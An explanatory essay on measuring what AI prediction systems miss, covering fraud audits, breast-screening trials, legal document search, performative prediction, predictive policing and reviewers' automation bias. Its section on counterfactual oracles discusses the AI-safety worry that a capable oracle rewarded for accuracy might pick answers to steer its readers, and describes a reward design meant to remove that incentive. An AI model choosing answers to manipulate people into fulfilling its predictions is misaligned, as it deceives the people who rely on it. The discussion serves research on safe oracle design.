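If the same 500 bad cases are spread over a million card payments, and the AI again flags 400 and gets 360 right, the 140 it misses are among the 999,600 unflagged payments. A random audit of 600 of these would most likely find no bad payments. When a random sample of n cases contains no bad ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For this audit, that is 0.5%, or about 5,000 missed bad payments, so a clean result would be consistent with a sensitivity as low as 7%. To find nine of the missed bad payments, the company would have to check about 64,000 unflagged ones.

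Cronin and Vickers show that the correction becomes unstable when there are few misses. In their 500-patient example, corrected sensitivity is 57% when 5 of the 40 patients with normal scans have cancer, 77% when 2 do, 87% when 1 does and 100% when none do. They found the same problem in published work. One study of a swab test for cervical cancer found no false negatives and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. A single false negative would have lowered that figure to 70%.

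They then simulated 5,000 patients, a tenth of them diseased, with a test whose true AUC was 0.750. About 10% of patients were checked, and the chance of a check rose with the test score. In five runs on the same patients, the checks found between zero and four diseased patients in the lower-scoring half, and the corrected AUC ranged from 0.550 to 0.852. The AUC did not track the number found, since the run with four gave 0.852 while two runs with two each gave 0.550 and 0.690. This is probably because the result depends heavily on how low the diseased patients scored. Only 0.6% of the lowest-scoring tenth were checked, or about 3 patients in 500, so one diseased patient found there stands for about 170.

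Over 2,000 runs the corrected AUC averaged 0.758, so the method was nearly unbiased. But any single study could be far off, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time. Checking more patients overall did not help if almost none of the low scorers were checked. In that case, even with 60% of patients checked, the intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time.

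A company can audit fewer claims for the same precision by using the AI's scores to decide how many to draw from each group. Suppose 120 of the 140 missed claims are among the 1,000 that scored just below the cutoff, and the other 20 are scattered over the remaining 8,600. Drawing 300 claims from each group gives an estimate about as precise as drawing 1,400 from the whole pile. Each claim still has a known chance of selection, so the estimate is unbiased even if the scores are poor. Skipping the low-scoring group would save money but miss the AI's most confident mistakes. Because only 300 of the 8,600 claims in that group are checked, each bad one found there counts as about 29 in the estimate.

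### Breast screening

Screening programmes cannot take biopsies from a random sample of women whose mammograms look normal, so they wait for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one is due. Doctors find most of these because a woman notices a symptom, so the evidence does not depend on what the AI flagged.

The strongest study of this kind is MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden of about 106,000 women. Half had standard double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. For the other half, an AI marked suspicious areas and sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that 6.4 cancers were detected per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. The higher detection rate doesn't show how many cancers the programme missed, and some of the extra cancers detected could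 be ones that would never have caused symptoms.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the follow-up results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a rate up to 20% higher with AI, and the data are consistent with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI-supported programme passed. Although the trial was large, the comparison is based on only 82 women with interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the group without AI, according to ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

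Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and interval cancers, so for the AI group it is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55). Much of the improvement comes from the extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 found at screening. If all of those were harmless, sensitivity to the rest would be about 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.55), or 76%. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The results are for radiologists working with the AI, and would not carry over to the AI working alone.

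Interval cancers are an imperfect count of misses. Some were not visible at screening. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the images of 46 women with interval cancers and classified 41% as true negatives. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists saw signs of cancer in only 37 of 119 earlier mammograms. Conversely, a slow-growing cancer that the programme missed counts as a correct negative if it causes no symptoms before the follow-up ends. Random assignment helps because both problems then affect the two groups in much the same way.

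Germany's PRAIM study is larger but did not assign women randomly. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared 260,739 women whose mammograms were read by at least one radiologist using AI support with 201,079 women whose radiologists did not use it. The adjusted cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. The researchers do not yet know the effect on interval cancers and expect to need two to three years of follow-up to find out.

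The AI also influenced which group a woman ended up in. Radiologists chose the software for each mammogram, and the worklist already displayed the AI's "normal" tags. Some radiologists read the tagged mammograms in the AI software and then switched to their usual program for the rest. As a result, the AI had tagged 59.4% of mammograms as normal in the AI group but only 53.3% in the comparison group. The comparison group thus had a higher share of suspicious cases. The researchers had not foreseen this and changed their analysis to adjust for the AI's prediction and for which radiologists read the images. Without adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0.

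Radiologists in PRAIM still read every mammogram, including those the AI tagged normal. They found 20 cancers among 154,891 such mammograms in the AI group and 25 among 107,164 in the comparison group, nearly twice the rate. The tag may have made radiologists less careful, or they may have moved odd-looking mammograms to their usual software. The numbers are too small to tell. Eisemann and colleagues also estimated that detection would still be 16.7% higher than without AI if nobody read the mammograms tagged normal. But the only missed cancers this estimate can count are those the radiologists found, because any that both they and the AI missed are not in the data yet.

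Many studies of AI in breast screening have the same gap. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies with about a million screens and found practically the same detection rate with AI as with conventional reading. Only seven of the studies linked negative screens to a cancer registry, and the other six reported only cancers found at screening. (The review is inconsistent on this point and says elsewhere that 11 studies included interval cancers.) Its conclusion that AI does not compromise sensitivity is stronger than much of its evidence supports, because two programmes can find the same number of cancers but miss different numbers.

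Most of the 13 studies ran an AI on old mammograms, which can bias the results against the AI. Radiologists had decided years earlier whom to examine further. If the AI flags a woman they had cleared, and she has a cancer that nobody has diagnosed, the study counts the flag as a false alarm.

The value of a registry link depends on how complete the records are. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes British screening services whose local databases held incomplete data on interval cancers. The researchers had to add known cases until each service matched its rate in the national system. Follow-up also takes years. British women return for screening about every three years, and CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) describes a three-year programme with nearly 700,000 women. If the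 trial follows all of them to their next screen, some results will arrive six years after it began. AI products change faster than that. The one in PRAIM had ten software updates during the study, and about three would be enough to leave a validator unsure which version the follow-up results apply to.

### Legal document search

In a large lawsuit, one side may have to search millions of emails and hand over the relevant ones. Software ranks the documents, lawyers review those near the top, and the rest go into a discard pile. In an elusion test, lawyers read a random sample from that pile. The elusion rate is the share of discarded documents that are relevant, which is m in the Begg and Greenes formula.

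A low elusion rate is easy to misread. Suppose the discard pile holds 940,000 documents, and lawyers find 12 relevant ones in a random sample of 2,400. The elusion rate is only 0.5%, but it implies that the search missed about 4,700 relevant documents. Whether that is a lot depends on how many relevant documents the search found.

| Relevant documents found | Estimated missed | Estimated sensitivity | 95% range |
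|---|---|---|---|
| 45,000 | 4,700 | 91% | 85% to 95% |
| 5,000 | 4,700 | 52% | 38% to 67% |

Anyone who receives an elusion rate should also ask for sensitivity, which lawyers call "recall", along with its range. If relevant documents are rare enough, even a search that found none of them would have a low elusion rate.

Lawyers who know a sample comes from the discard pile expect its documents to be irrelevant, so the sample should be mixed with documents the software ranked highly before they review it. If they find relevant documents and use them to retrain the software, they need to draw a new sample, because the old one doesn't measure what the new version misses.

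### Online platforms

Social media companies often report what share of the posts they removed were found by their own systems before any user complained. Meta, which owns Facebook, calls this the proactive rate. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts that break its rules, 95,000 found by AI and 5,000 through user complaints. The proactive rate is 95%. If there were 200,000 such posts in total, the AI found 47.5% of them, and if there were 2 million, it found 4.75%. The proactive rate is the same in both cases because it leaves out posts that neither the AI nor users found. If users stopped complaining, the rate would rise to 100% without the AI finding any more posts.

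Prevalence is a better measure of what gets through. The platform draws a random sample of views, has people judge the post in each one, and reports the share of views that were of rule-breaking posts. If 50 out of 100,000 sampled views were of such posts, prevalence is 0.05%, with a range of about 0.04% to 0.07%. The AI does not choose which views are sampled. Counting views instead of posts gives more weight to posts that many people saw and rewards the platform for removing a post quickly.

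However, prevalence measures what remains after removal, so it can fall even if the AI's sensitivity hasn't improved, because people posted fewer bad things or the company narrowed its rules. To tell these causes apart from a real improvement, a validator can have reviewers apply one fixed set of rules to random samples from both periods, including posts sampled at upload, before the AI has acted. The share of bad posts in the upload samples that the AI later removes directly estimates its sensitivity.

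### Estimating misses from two detectors

Capture-recapture is a method for estimating the number of missed cases without an audit. Biologists use it to count fish. They catch and mark some, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of the population.

Suppose the insurer runs a second detector on the same 10,000 claims, and reviewers confirm everything that either one flags. The first detector finds 360 bad claims and the second finds 300, with 270 in common. The estimated total is

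total = (found by first × found by second) / found by both = (360 × 300) / 270 = 400

The first detector would then have a sensitivity of 360 out of 400, or 90%. But there are really 500 bad claims, so its sensitivity is 72%. Together the detectors found 390, so the method gives an estimate of 10 claims missed by both, when the real number is 110.

The formula is valid if the second detector is as likely to catch a claim that the first one missed as a claim that it caught. Here the second detector caught 270 of the 360 claims that the first one found, or 75%, but only 30 of the 140 that it missed, or 21%. Their errors are correlated because both detectors do well on crude fraud and badly on subtle fraud. If their errors were independent, both would miss about 56 claims, not 110. Two models trained on the same past investigations are likely to have this problem, since neither has seen examples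 of the fraud that investigators never found. Reviewing only the claims on which the detectors disagree would not help, because they agree on the 110 claims that both miss.

When errors are correlated in this way, capture-recapture gives a minimum for the number of bad cases and a maximum for sensitivity. That can be enough to reject an AI, but not to approve one. If the second detector instead concentrates on claims that the first one passed, the two will overlap less and the estimated total will be too high.

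A second source that works from different information, such as tip-offs from repair shops, should share fewer of the AI's mistakes. A small random audit can test whether it does. If the second detector's errors were unrelated to the first's, it should have caught about 7 of the 9 bad claims in the audit of 600. With the correlation in this example, it would have caught about 2.

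## When the prediction changes the outcome

An audit of unflagged insurance claims works because each claim was already good or bad when the AI scored it. Forecasts often have no such fixed answer. If a bank charges an applicant more interest because its model rates her as risky, the higher payments make her more likely to default. If she defaults, the prediction counts as correct, even though she might have repaid a cheaper loan.

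*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce performative prediction, which is prediction that changes the outcome or population it is about. Such a prediction is self-fulfilling if it makes itself more likely to come true, and self-defeating if it makes itself less likely to. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a hospital example of each. Doctors who see a high predicted risk of death may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies, so the prediction looks more accurate than it was. When a model predicts that a discharged patient will soon be readmitted, the hospital arranges follow-up care and she stays well, so the prediction looks less accurate than it was.

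### Stable and optimal models

Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the cases and outcomes that arise once people use the model. Let ℓ(z; θ) be the model's error on case z, and let E mean the average. The performative risk of a model is its average error on the data it helps to produce:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

The optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all:

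θ_optimal = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A stable model is the best one for the data that it produced itself:

θ_stable = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_stable)

To test whether a model is stable, we compare it with other models on the same data. To find an optimal model, we must also account for the different data each model would have produced.

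Suppose a bank predicts that a borrower will repay with probability s, and a higher prediction brings a lower interest rate, so that the true probability is 0.6 + 0.2s. If the bank predicts 70%, then 74% repay. It retrains the model and predicts 74%, and 74.8% repay. After a few more rounds it predicts 75% and 75% repay, so retraining no longer changes the prediction. But a prediction of 83% would have a lower average squared error (0.183 instead of 0.188), even though only 77% would repay. The higher prediction leads more people to repay, which makes the outcome less uncertain, and this reduces the error by more than the overprediction adds.

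Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is how far the data can move when the model's settings change by one unit, γ is how sharply the error function curves around its minimum, and β is how quickly that function's slope can change. Each round of retraining then shrinks the distance to the stable point to at most εβ/γ of what it was. If the data change too much in response to the model, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Retraining then makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

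When retraining stops changing a bank's model, this shows only that the model is stable, not that it is optimal. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that anyone can check stability with one model and the data it produced. Checking that a model is optimal requires knowing what data every other model would have produced.

Economists argued about forecasts that change their own outcomes long before machine learning. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, recounts that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because publishing a prediction can make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that some forecasts stay correct after publication. Perdomo shows that an algorithm can find such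 forecasts efficiently, however people react to them.

He also shows that they can be terrible. Suppose an event's probability is always within one percentage point of the published forecast, slightly higher for forecasts up to 50% and slightly lower for those above. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly more than 50% is almost perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as forecast. No other forecast would do better on the resulting data. Yet the squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example, while a forecast of 0% or 100% would have had an error of 0.01.

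Those two better forecasts also show a limit of performative risk. They are equally accurate, but the event happens 1% of the time after one and 99% of the time after the other. If the event is a patient's recovery, accuracy gives no reason to prefer the forecast that makes recovery likely.

### When a pilot misleads

A company may try a model on some of its users before releasing it to everyone. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study what such a pilot reveals about everyone else when people in both groups react to the predictions. In one example, a routing app tests new predictions on drivers in San Francisco before releasing them to the whole Bay Area. In the worst case, the San Francisco drivers do what the app predicts, so retraining on their data keeps confirming the model, while drivers elsewhere do the opposite. The error after release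 is then as high as possible, even though the pilot showed the lowest possible error.

A guarantee has to cover this case if the company knows only a limit on how strongly people react, even though the paper does not find that people usually behave this way. The guarantee weakens as a larger share of pilot users reacts, so the company learns less about everyone else.

The researchers illustrate this with records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. A job centre might offer training to those with a high predicted risk of long unemployment, which would make the prediction self-defeating. Within 14 days, at least one recorded characteristic changed for 1,816 people (3%). The researchers can then guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the model's error in the wider population exceeds its error in the sample by at most 0.3. This bound is loose, since giving everyone a 50% chance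 would score 0.69 on the same scale. Sampling accounts for only 0.01 of the 0.3 and people's possible reactions for the other 0.29, so a larger pilot with the same share of reactions would hardly help. The records do not include any model's past predictions, so the example illustrates the calculation but does not measure a real effect.

Rodemann and colleagues suggest releasing the model's first version, fitted before anyone could react, because it has the tightest guarantee. The later pilot rounds are still useful for estimating what share of people will react.

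### A harmful model whose AUC rises

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It keeps the treatment for those with the longest predicted survival. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it helped.

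Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and the model gives everyone with a slow-growing tumor the higher score.

| | Fast-growing: survivors | Slow-growing: survivors | Deaths | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: doctors treat everyone | 40 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 90 | 0.65 |
| After: doctors treat only slow-growing tumors | 20 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 110 | 0.75 |

The AUC is based on pairing every survivor with every patient who died. Before the change there are 110 × 90 = 9,900 pairs. The survivor has the higher score in 70 × 60 = 4,200 of them, and another 4,500 are ties, which count half. The AUC is therefore (4,200 + 2,250) / 9,900, or 0.65. After the change, 20 more patients die, so there are again 90 × 110 = 9,900 pairs, now with 5,600 in the right order and 3,700 ties. The extra deaths raise the AUC to 0.75, meaning that the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than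 before.

A calibration check would show an error at first, because the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors and only 20% survive. The usual response is to retrain the model, which lowers the prediction to 20%. Doctors still withhold the treatment, 20% still survive, and the model is now stable and perfectly calibrated on current data. Someone who sees only this data cannot tell that 40% would survive with treatment.

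A beneficial model can look as if it is failing. Suppose that without a preventive drug, 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients have heart attacks. Doctors start giving the drug to patients the model rates as high-risk, and heart attacks in that group fall to 20. The model's AUC drops from 0.70 to 0.60, and a hospital that monitors only the AUC might withdraw a model that prevents 20 heart attacks.

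What a change in AUC means therefore depends on what the model predicts and whom doctors treated before.

| What the model predicts | Whom doctors treated before | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good outcome, and doctors now treat those likely to have it | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| A good outcome, and doctors now treat those likely to have it | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| A bad outcome, and doctors now treat those at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
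| A bad outcome, and doctors now treat those at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The table assumes two groups of patients of fixed size. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer it for checking afterwards whether a model that a hospital adopted without proper testing did harm. They do not recommend it for evaluating new models. Their simulations show that harmful models can raise the AUC by more than 0.1 even when treatment effects are not unusually strong.

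They also prove that, in the same setting, a model that was calibrated before doctors used it stays calibrated afterwards only if, for each group, the treatment stayed the same or made no difference to the outcome. So if a vendor advertises good calibration both before and after launch, it implies that the model did not change patients' outcomes. Real calibration checks are less conclusive because they pool different patients who have the same score, and benefits to some could cancel out harm to others. The paper notes that US and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI still centers on predictive performance.

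### Predictive policing

In predictive policing, forecasts affect where police look for crime, and what they find goes into the next forecast. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* models this with an urn of red and black balls, each color standing for the recorded crimes in one of two neighborhoods. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching neighborhood and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same color.

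If both neighborhoods have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value that depends on the urn's starting balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every long-run split is equally likely. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one neighborhood and an 11% chance in the other, the second neighborhood eventually gets all the patrols, although a proportional split would give it 52%. Patrols there find crime slightly more often, which adds more balls for that neighborhood and leads to more patrols, which then find more crimes.

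The researchers ran the urn model on the two districts of Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents, using estimates of drug use in each. Allocating patrols in proportion to drug use would have sent 56.7% of them to the district with more of it, but the simulation ended up sending all of them there. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not remove it.

Their remedy is to discard some of the records. If police patrol one neighborhood 90% of the time and the other 10%, the department drops 90% of the crimes that patrols discover in the first and 10% of those in the second. If crime rates are equal, both neighborhoods then contribute equally to the records, since 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. This has the same effect as weighting each record by the inverse of its chance of collection. The department must know the chance of patrol in every neighborhood, and the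 method may fail if police notice crime more readily in some neighborhoods than in others. The urn model also assumes that patrols do not deter crime. If they do, a forecast could reduce crime in a neighborhood while increasing the number of crimes recorded there.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac had earlier tested the algorithm of PredPol, a commercial system, on Oakland's records of drug crime. *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), Lum's summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, reports that the algorithm would have sent police almost exclusively to poorer, minority neighborhoods, where they had already recorded most drug crimes. Public health data suggested that drug use was much more widespread. Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias* reports that the algorithm would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people,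 though the two groups' estimated drug use was about equal.

This was a simulation that did not use predictions PredPol had made for a police force (The Markup, 2021). PredPol told the news site Mic that it does not predict drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively (*Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*). PredPol's founders later studied Los Angeles and found that the arrest rate for people of color was about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the hot spots. That suggests the software was no worse than the analysts, but analysts who rely on the same police records could make the same mistakes.

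### Retraining on accepted cases only

A lender's model can change who repays. It can also keep the lender from learning whether the people it refused would have repaid, a problem called selective labels. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only on accepted cases can move a model as far as possible from the stable point it would reach with complete data.

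The proof uses a very simple model, which we can describe as a bank's model for scoring loan applicants. Suppose every applicant would repay, and 10% of applicants own a home. The model has one setting, which raises homeowners' scores and lowers everyone else's by the same amount. With complete data, the best setting is zero, because any other value would underrate 90% of applicants. But if the setting starts even slightly above zero, the bank accepts only homeowners. They all repay, and retraining on that data pushes the setting to its maximum. This happens even though the predictions do not affect whether anyone repays.

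The proposed remedy sets a lower and an upper limit on each refused applicant's chance of repaying, and trains the model against a worst case within those limits. The resulting model is guaranteed to stay within a calculable distance of the stable point. That distance grows with the share of applicants refused and the gap between the limits. In lending simulations, this method came close to retraining with every outcome known. But the stable point may itself be a bad model.

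### Withholding the prediction

The most direct way to stop a prediction from changing its outcome is not to show it to anyone. In silent running, a hospital lets a model score patients for several months without showing staff the scores, then compares the scores with the patients' outcomes. If the model flags a patient for sepsis and the patient stays well, the flag was not the reason, although doctors may have treated the patient early on their own judgment.

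Silent running measures accuracy under existing care, so it gives little evidence of what will happen when doctors act on the scores. In the radiotherapy example, it would have shown an AUC of 0.65 and perfect calibration, with no sign of the 20 later deaths. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) treats use and non-use of a system as separate conditions, which makes it possible to define a "deployment effect". A silent run covers only non-use. Its results also go out of date as care changes, and it withholds alarms that might have helped someone, so the hospital should fix the run's length in advance.

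Randomizing who sees the prediction provides evidence of outcomes both with and without it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the best test to be a cluster randomized trial, which gives some caregivers access to the model and others none, then compares their patients' outcomes. Randomizing caregivers rather than patients also avoids the risk that a doctor will apply what she has learned from the model to patients whose scores she cannot see. The MASAI trial of breast screening was able to randomize the women instead because the AI handled each mammogram separately.

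In such a trial, the patients whose doctors don't see the model's scores show how accurate those scores are, and the difference in outcomes between the two halves shows whether using the model helps. If each half of a radiotherapy trial had 200 patients, about 110 would survive without the model and 90 with it. That difference of 10 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the trial could easily miss even this much harm. With 1,000 patients in each half, the margin would be about 4 points. It would be wider if the trial randomized whole hospitals, because outcomes vary between hospitals.

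Models and care keep changing after a trial ends. A permanent holdout group is a small random share of cases, say 5%, in which nobody acts on the model's prediction. New cases keep entering the group, so no one has to stay in it permanently. The group provides new outcomes that the model did not influence, which can be used to test each later version. But it is often too small for precise estimates. A hospital with 20,000 patients a year would hold out 1,000, and if 50 of them develop sepsis, a measured sensitivity of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

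Holdouts also become harder to justify as evidence grows that the model helps, because some patients go without it. Holding out individuals does not work when one person's prediction affects another person's outcome. A traffic app's directions affect traffic even for drivers who don't use it, so a routing company would have to hold out whole cities.

### Judging decisions by their outcomes

If a model is meant to help patients survive, a hospital can judge it by counting survivors. In the radiotherapy example, the AUC improved but deaths rose from 90 to 110, and the deaths are what matter. But deaths may also rise after a launch because of a bad winter, or fall because of a new drug, so van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer randomized trials to before-and-after comparisons.

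They also recommend models that predict the outcome under each possible treatment. Such a model might predict that a patient with a fast-growing tumor has a 40% chance of surviving with radiotherapy and 20% without. The doctor's decision would not make either number wrong, and she needs to know the difference between them. Similarly, Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a bank could predict default separately for each interest rate, though this would not stop customers from changing their behavior to get a better score. To build these models, developers need either large randomized trials or records of everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and such complete records are rare.

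### Counterfactual oracles

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that can only answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) worry in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that a very capable oracle rewarded for accuracy might choose answers for their effect on its readers. Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer.

1. Someone asks a question whose answer an automatic system can later measure, such as a company's profit next year.
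2. In a small random share of cases, people never see the oracle's answer. The automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it.
3. In all other cases, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the answer was withheld and 0 otherwise, F is the outcome, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a scoring rule that gives the best average score to an honest estimate. The oracle does best by reporting what it expects to happen if nobody reads the answer. It gains nothing from a self-fulfilling prophecy because, as *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains, events in the world where people do read the answer do not affect its reward.

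The design has practical limits. An oracle with 1% of its answers withheld learns from only 100 of every 10,000 questions. When an answer is withheld, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict what people will do after reading the second one's answer. Asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if doctors still try it when the answer is withheld. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes withholding answers only inside the model that the system uses for planning. This variant loses no answers, but a validator would still need some answers to be really withheld in order to check them.

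Even a perfect counterfactual oracle can be wrong about what happens once people see its prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke simulated one that predicts the profits of 26 companies. When people see a prediction, the company's profit becomes 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would have made 6, the oracle learns to predict 6, and the company then makes 7.8. The oracle's error fell to zero for withheld answers but not for published ones. For this company, the only forecast that would come true after publication is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

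A counterfactual answer, which predicts what would happen if nobody read it, is useful as a warning because people want to know what will happen if they do nothing. For other questions, Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that it describes the wrong world, since whoever asks will read the answer. But if the oracle takes its readers into account, there may be several answers that would each prove correct once published. In his example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each prove correct, so an oracle that picks one of them helps determine whether the company succeeds.

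Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities instead. This would be the smallest set that contains the resulting probability no matter which part of the set readers believe and act on. A fixed rule determines the set, so the oracle has nothing to choose. But to calculate it, the oracle needs to estimate how people would react to many different answers. It publishes only one, so a validator can check only the estimate for that answer against what people did.

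## When human reviewers see the AI's answer first

Withholding a prediction stops it from changing the outcome. Even when the outcome is already fixed, an AI's answer can distort its record if the person who enters the label sees the answer first. In the claims example, reviewers confirmed 360 of the AI's 400 flags, and the resulting precision of 90% was correct because they judged every claim for themselves. Suppose they instead see the AI's fraud score when they open a claim, and wrongly confirm 20 of the other 40 flags. Recorded precision then rises to 95%, with 380 flags confirmed.

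If reviewers confirm every correct flag and a share a of the wrong ones, then

recorded precision = p + a × (1 − p)

where p is the true precision. With a at one half, a drop in true precision from 90% to 50% shows up as a drop from 95% to 75%. With a at 1, recorded precision is 100% for any AI.

Two biases can raise *a*. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. For example, the teacher who sees a suggested mark of 14 before reading an essay may give a mark close to 14. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Sánchez notes that researchers first described this bias in aviation.

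A reviewer's agreement is stronger evidence that the AI is right if she rarely agrees with wrong answers. Suppose she agrees with 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Her agreement multiplies the odds that the AI is right by 9.5. If seeing the AI's answer first raises the 10% to 60%, her agreement multiplies those odds by only about 1.6.

### Radiologists shown wrong suggestions

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans. Each read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI's marks and once without. The AI had raised at least one false alarm on ten of the scans. The three least experienced readers rated the falsely marked spots "certainly not" an aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with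 it. For board-certified radiologists the count fell from 18 to 14, and for the three most experienced readers it stayed at 19.

The AI also helped the least experienced readers, who found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. A hospital may therefore have good reason to show its staff the marks, but it can't use readings made with the marks visible to measure how often the marks are right.

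Training seemed to protect readers from wrong AI estimates in a simulation by Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. Twenty radiology residents read written descriptions of invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Early-stage residents chose the correct next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. Advanced residents' accuracy barely changed, at 90.7% and 89.3%.

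Experience does not reliably protect reviewers from being misled by an AI's wrong answers. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists saw ten correct suggestions, supposedly from an AI, and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. Even very experienced readers classified only 45.5% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of AIs in clinical use, so the size of the drop may be different in practice. In another trial Sánchez reviews, wrong advice from a language model misled physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI.

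A reader can also take the absence of an AI prompt as a sign that nothing is wrong. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts, in a test set that deliberately included many AI errors. On the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. An auditor who sees that the AI did not flag a claim may likewise overlook an error in it.

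Some evidence suggests that people can defer more to colleagues than to an AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), a second reader reviewed a first opinion from either an AI or a colleague. When the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if it came from the AI rather than a colleague. A validator should therefore hide earlier human answers from reviewers, as well as the AI's.

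### Annotators shown suggested labels

Many datasets used to test AI have labels that a model suggested and people approved. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how this affects a model's score. Annotators read 200 quotes from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines, and marked which of 20 themes each quote contained. Five people labeled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

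The majority vote of annotators who saw no suggestions included 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had given. When other annotators saw GPT-4's labels first, their majority vote included 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the interface displayed the labels. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent this. The same GPT-4 answers had an average F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and sensitivity) of 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

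Agreement among several annotators is not independent confirmation if they all saw the same suggestion. All five annotators agreed with 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked unaided, and with 38% when the interface had already highlighted those labels. Hiring experts doesn't help much either. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' agreement with a model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% once they saw its suggestions.

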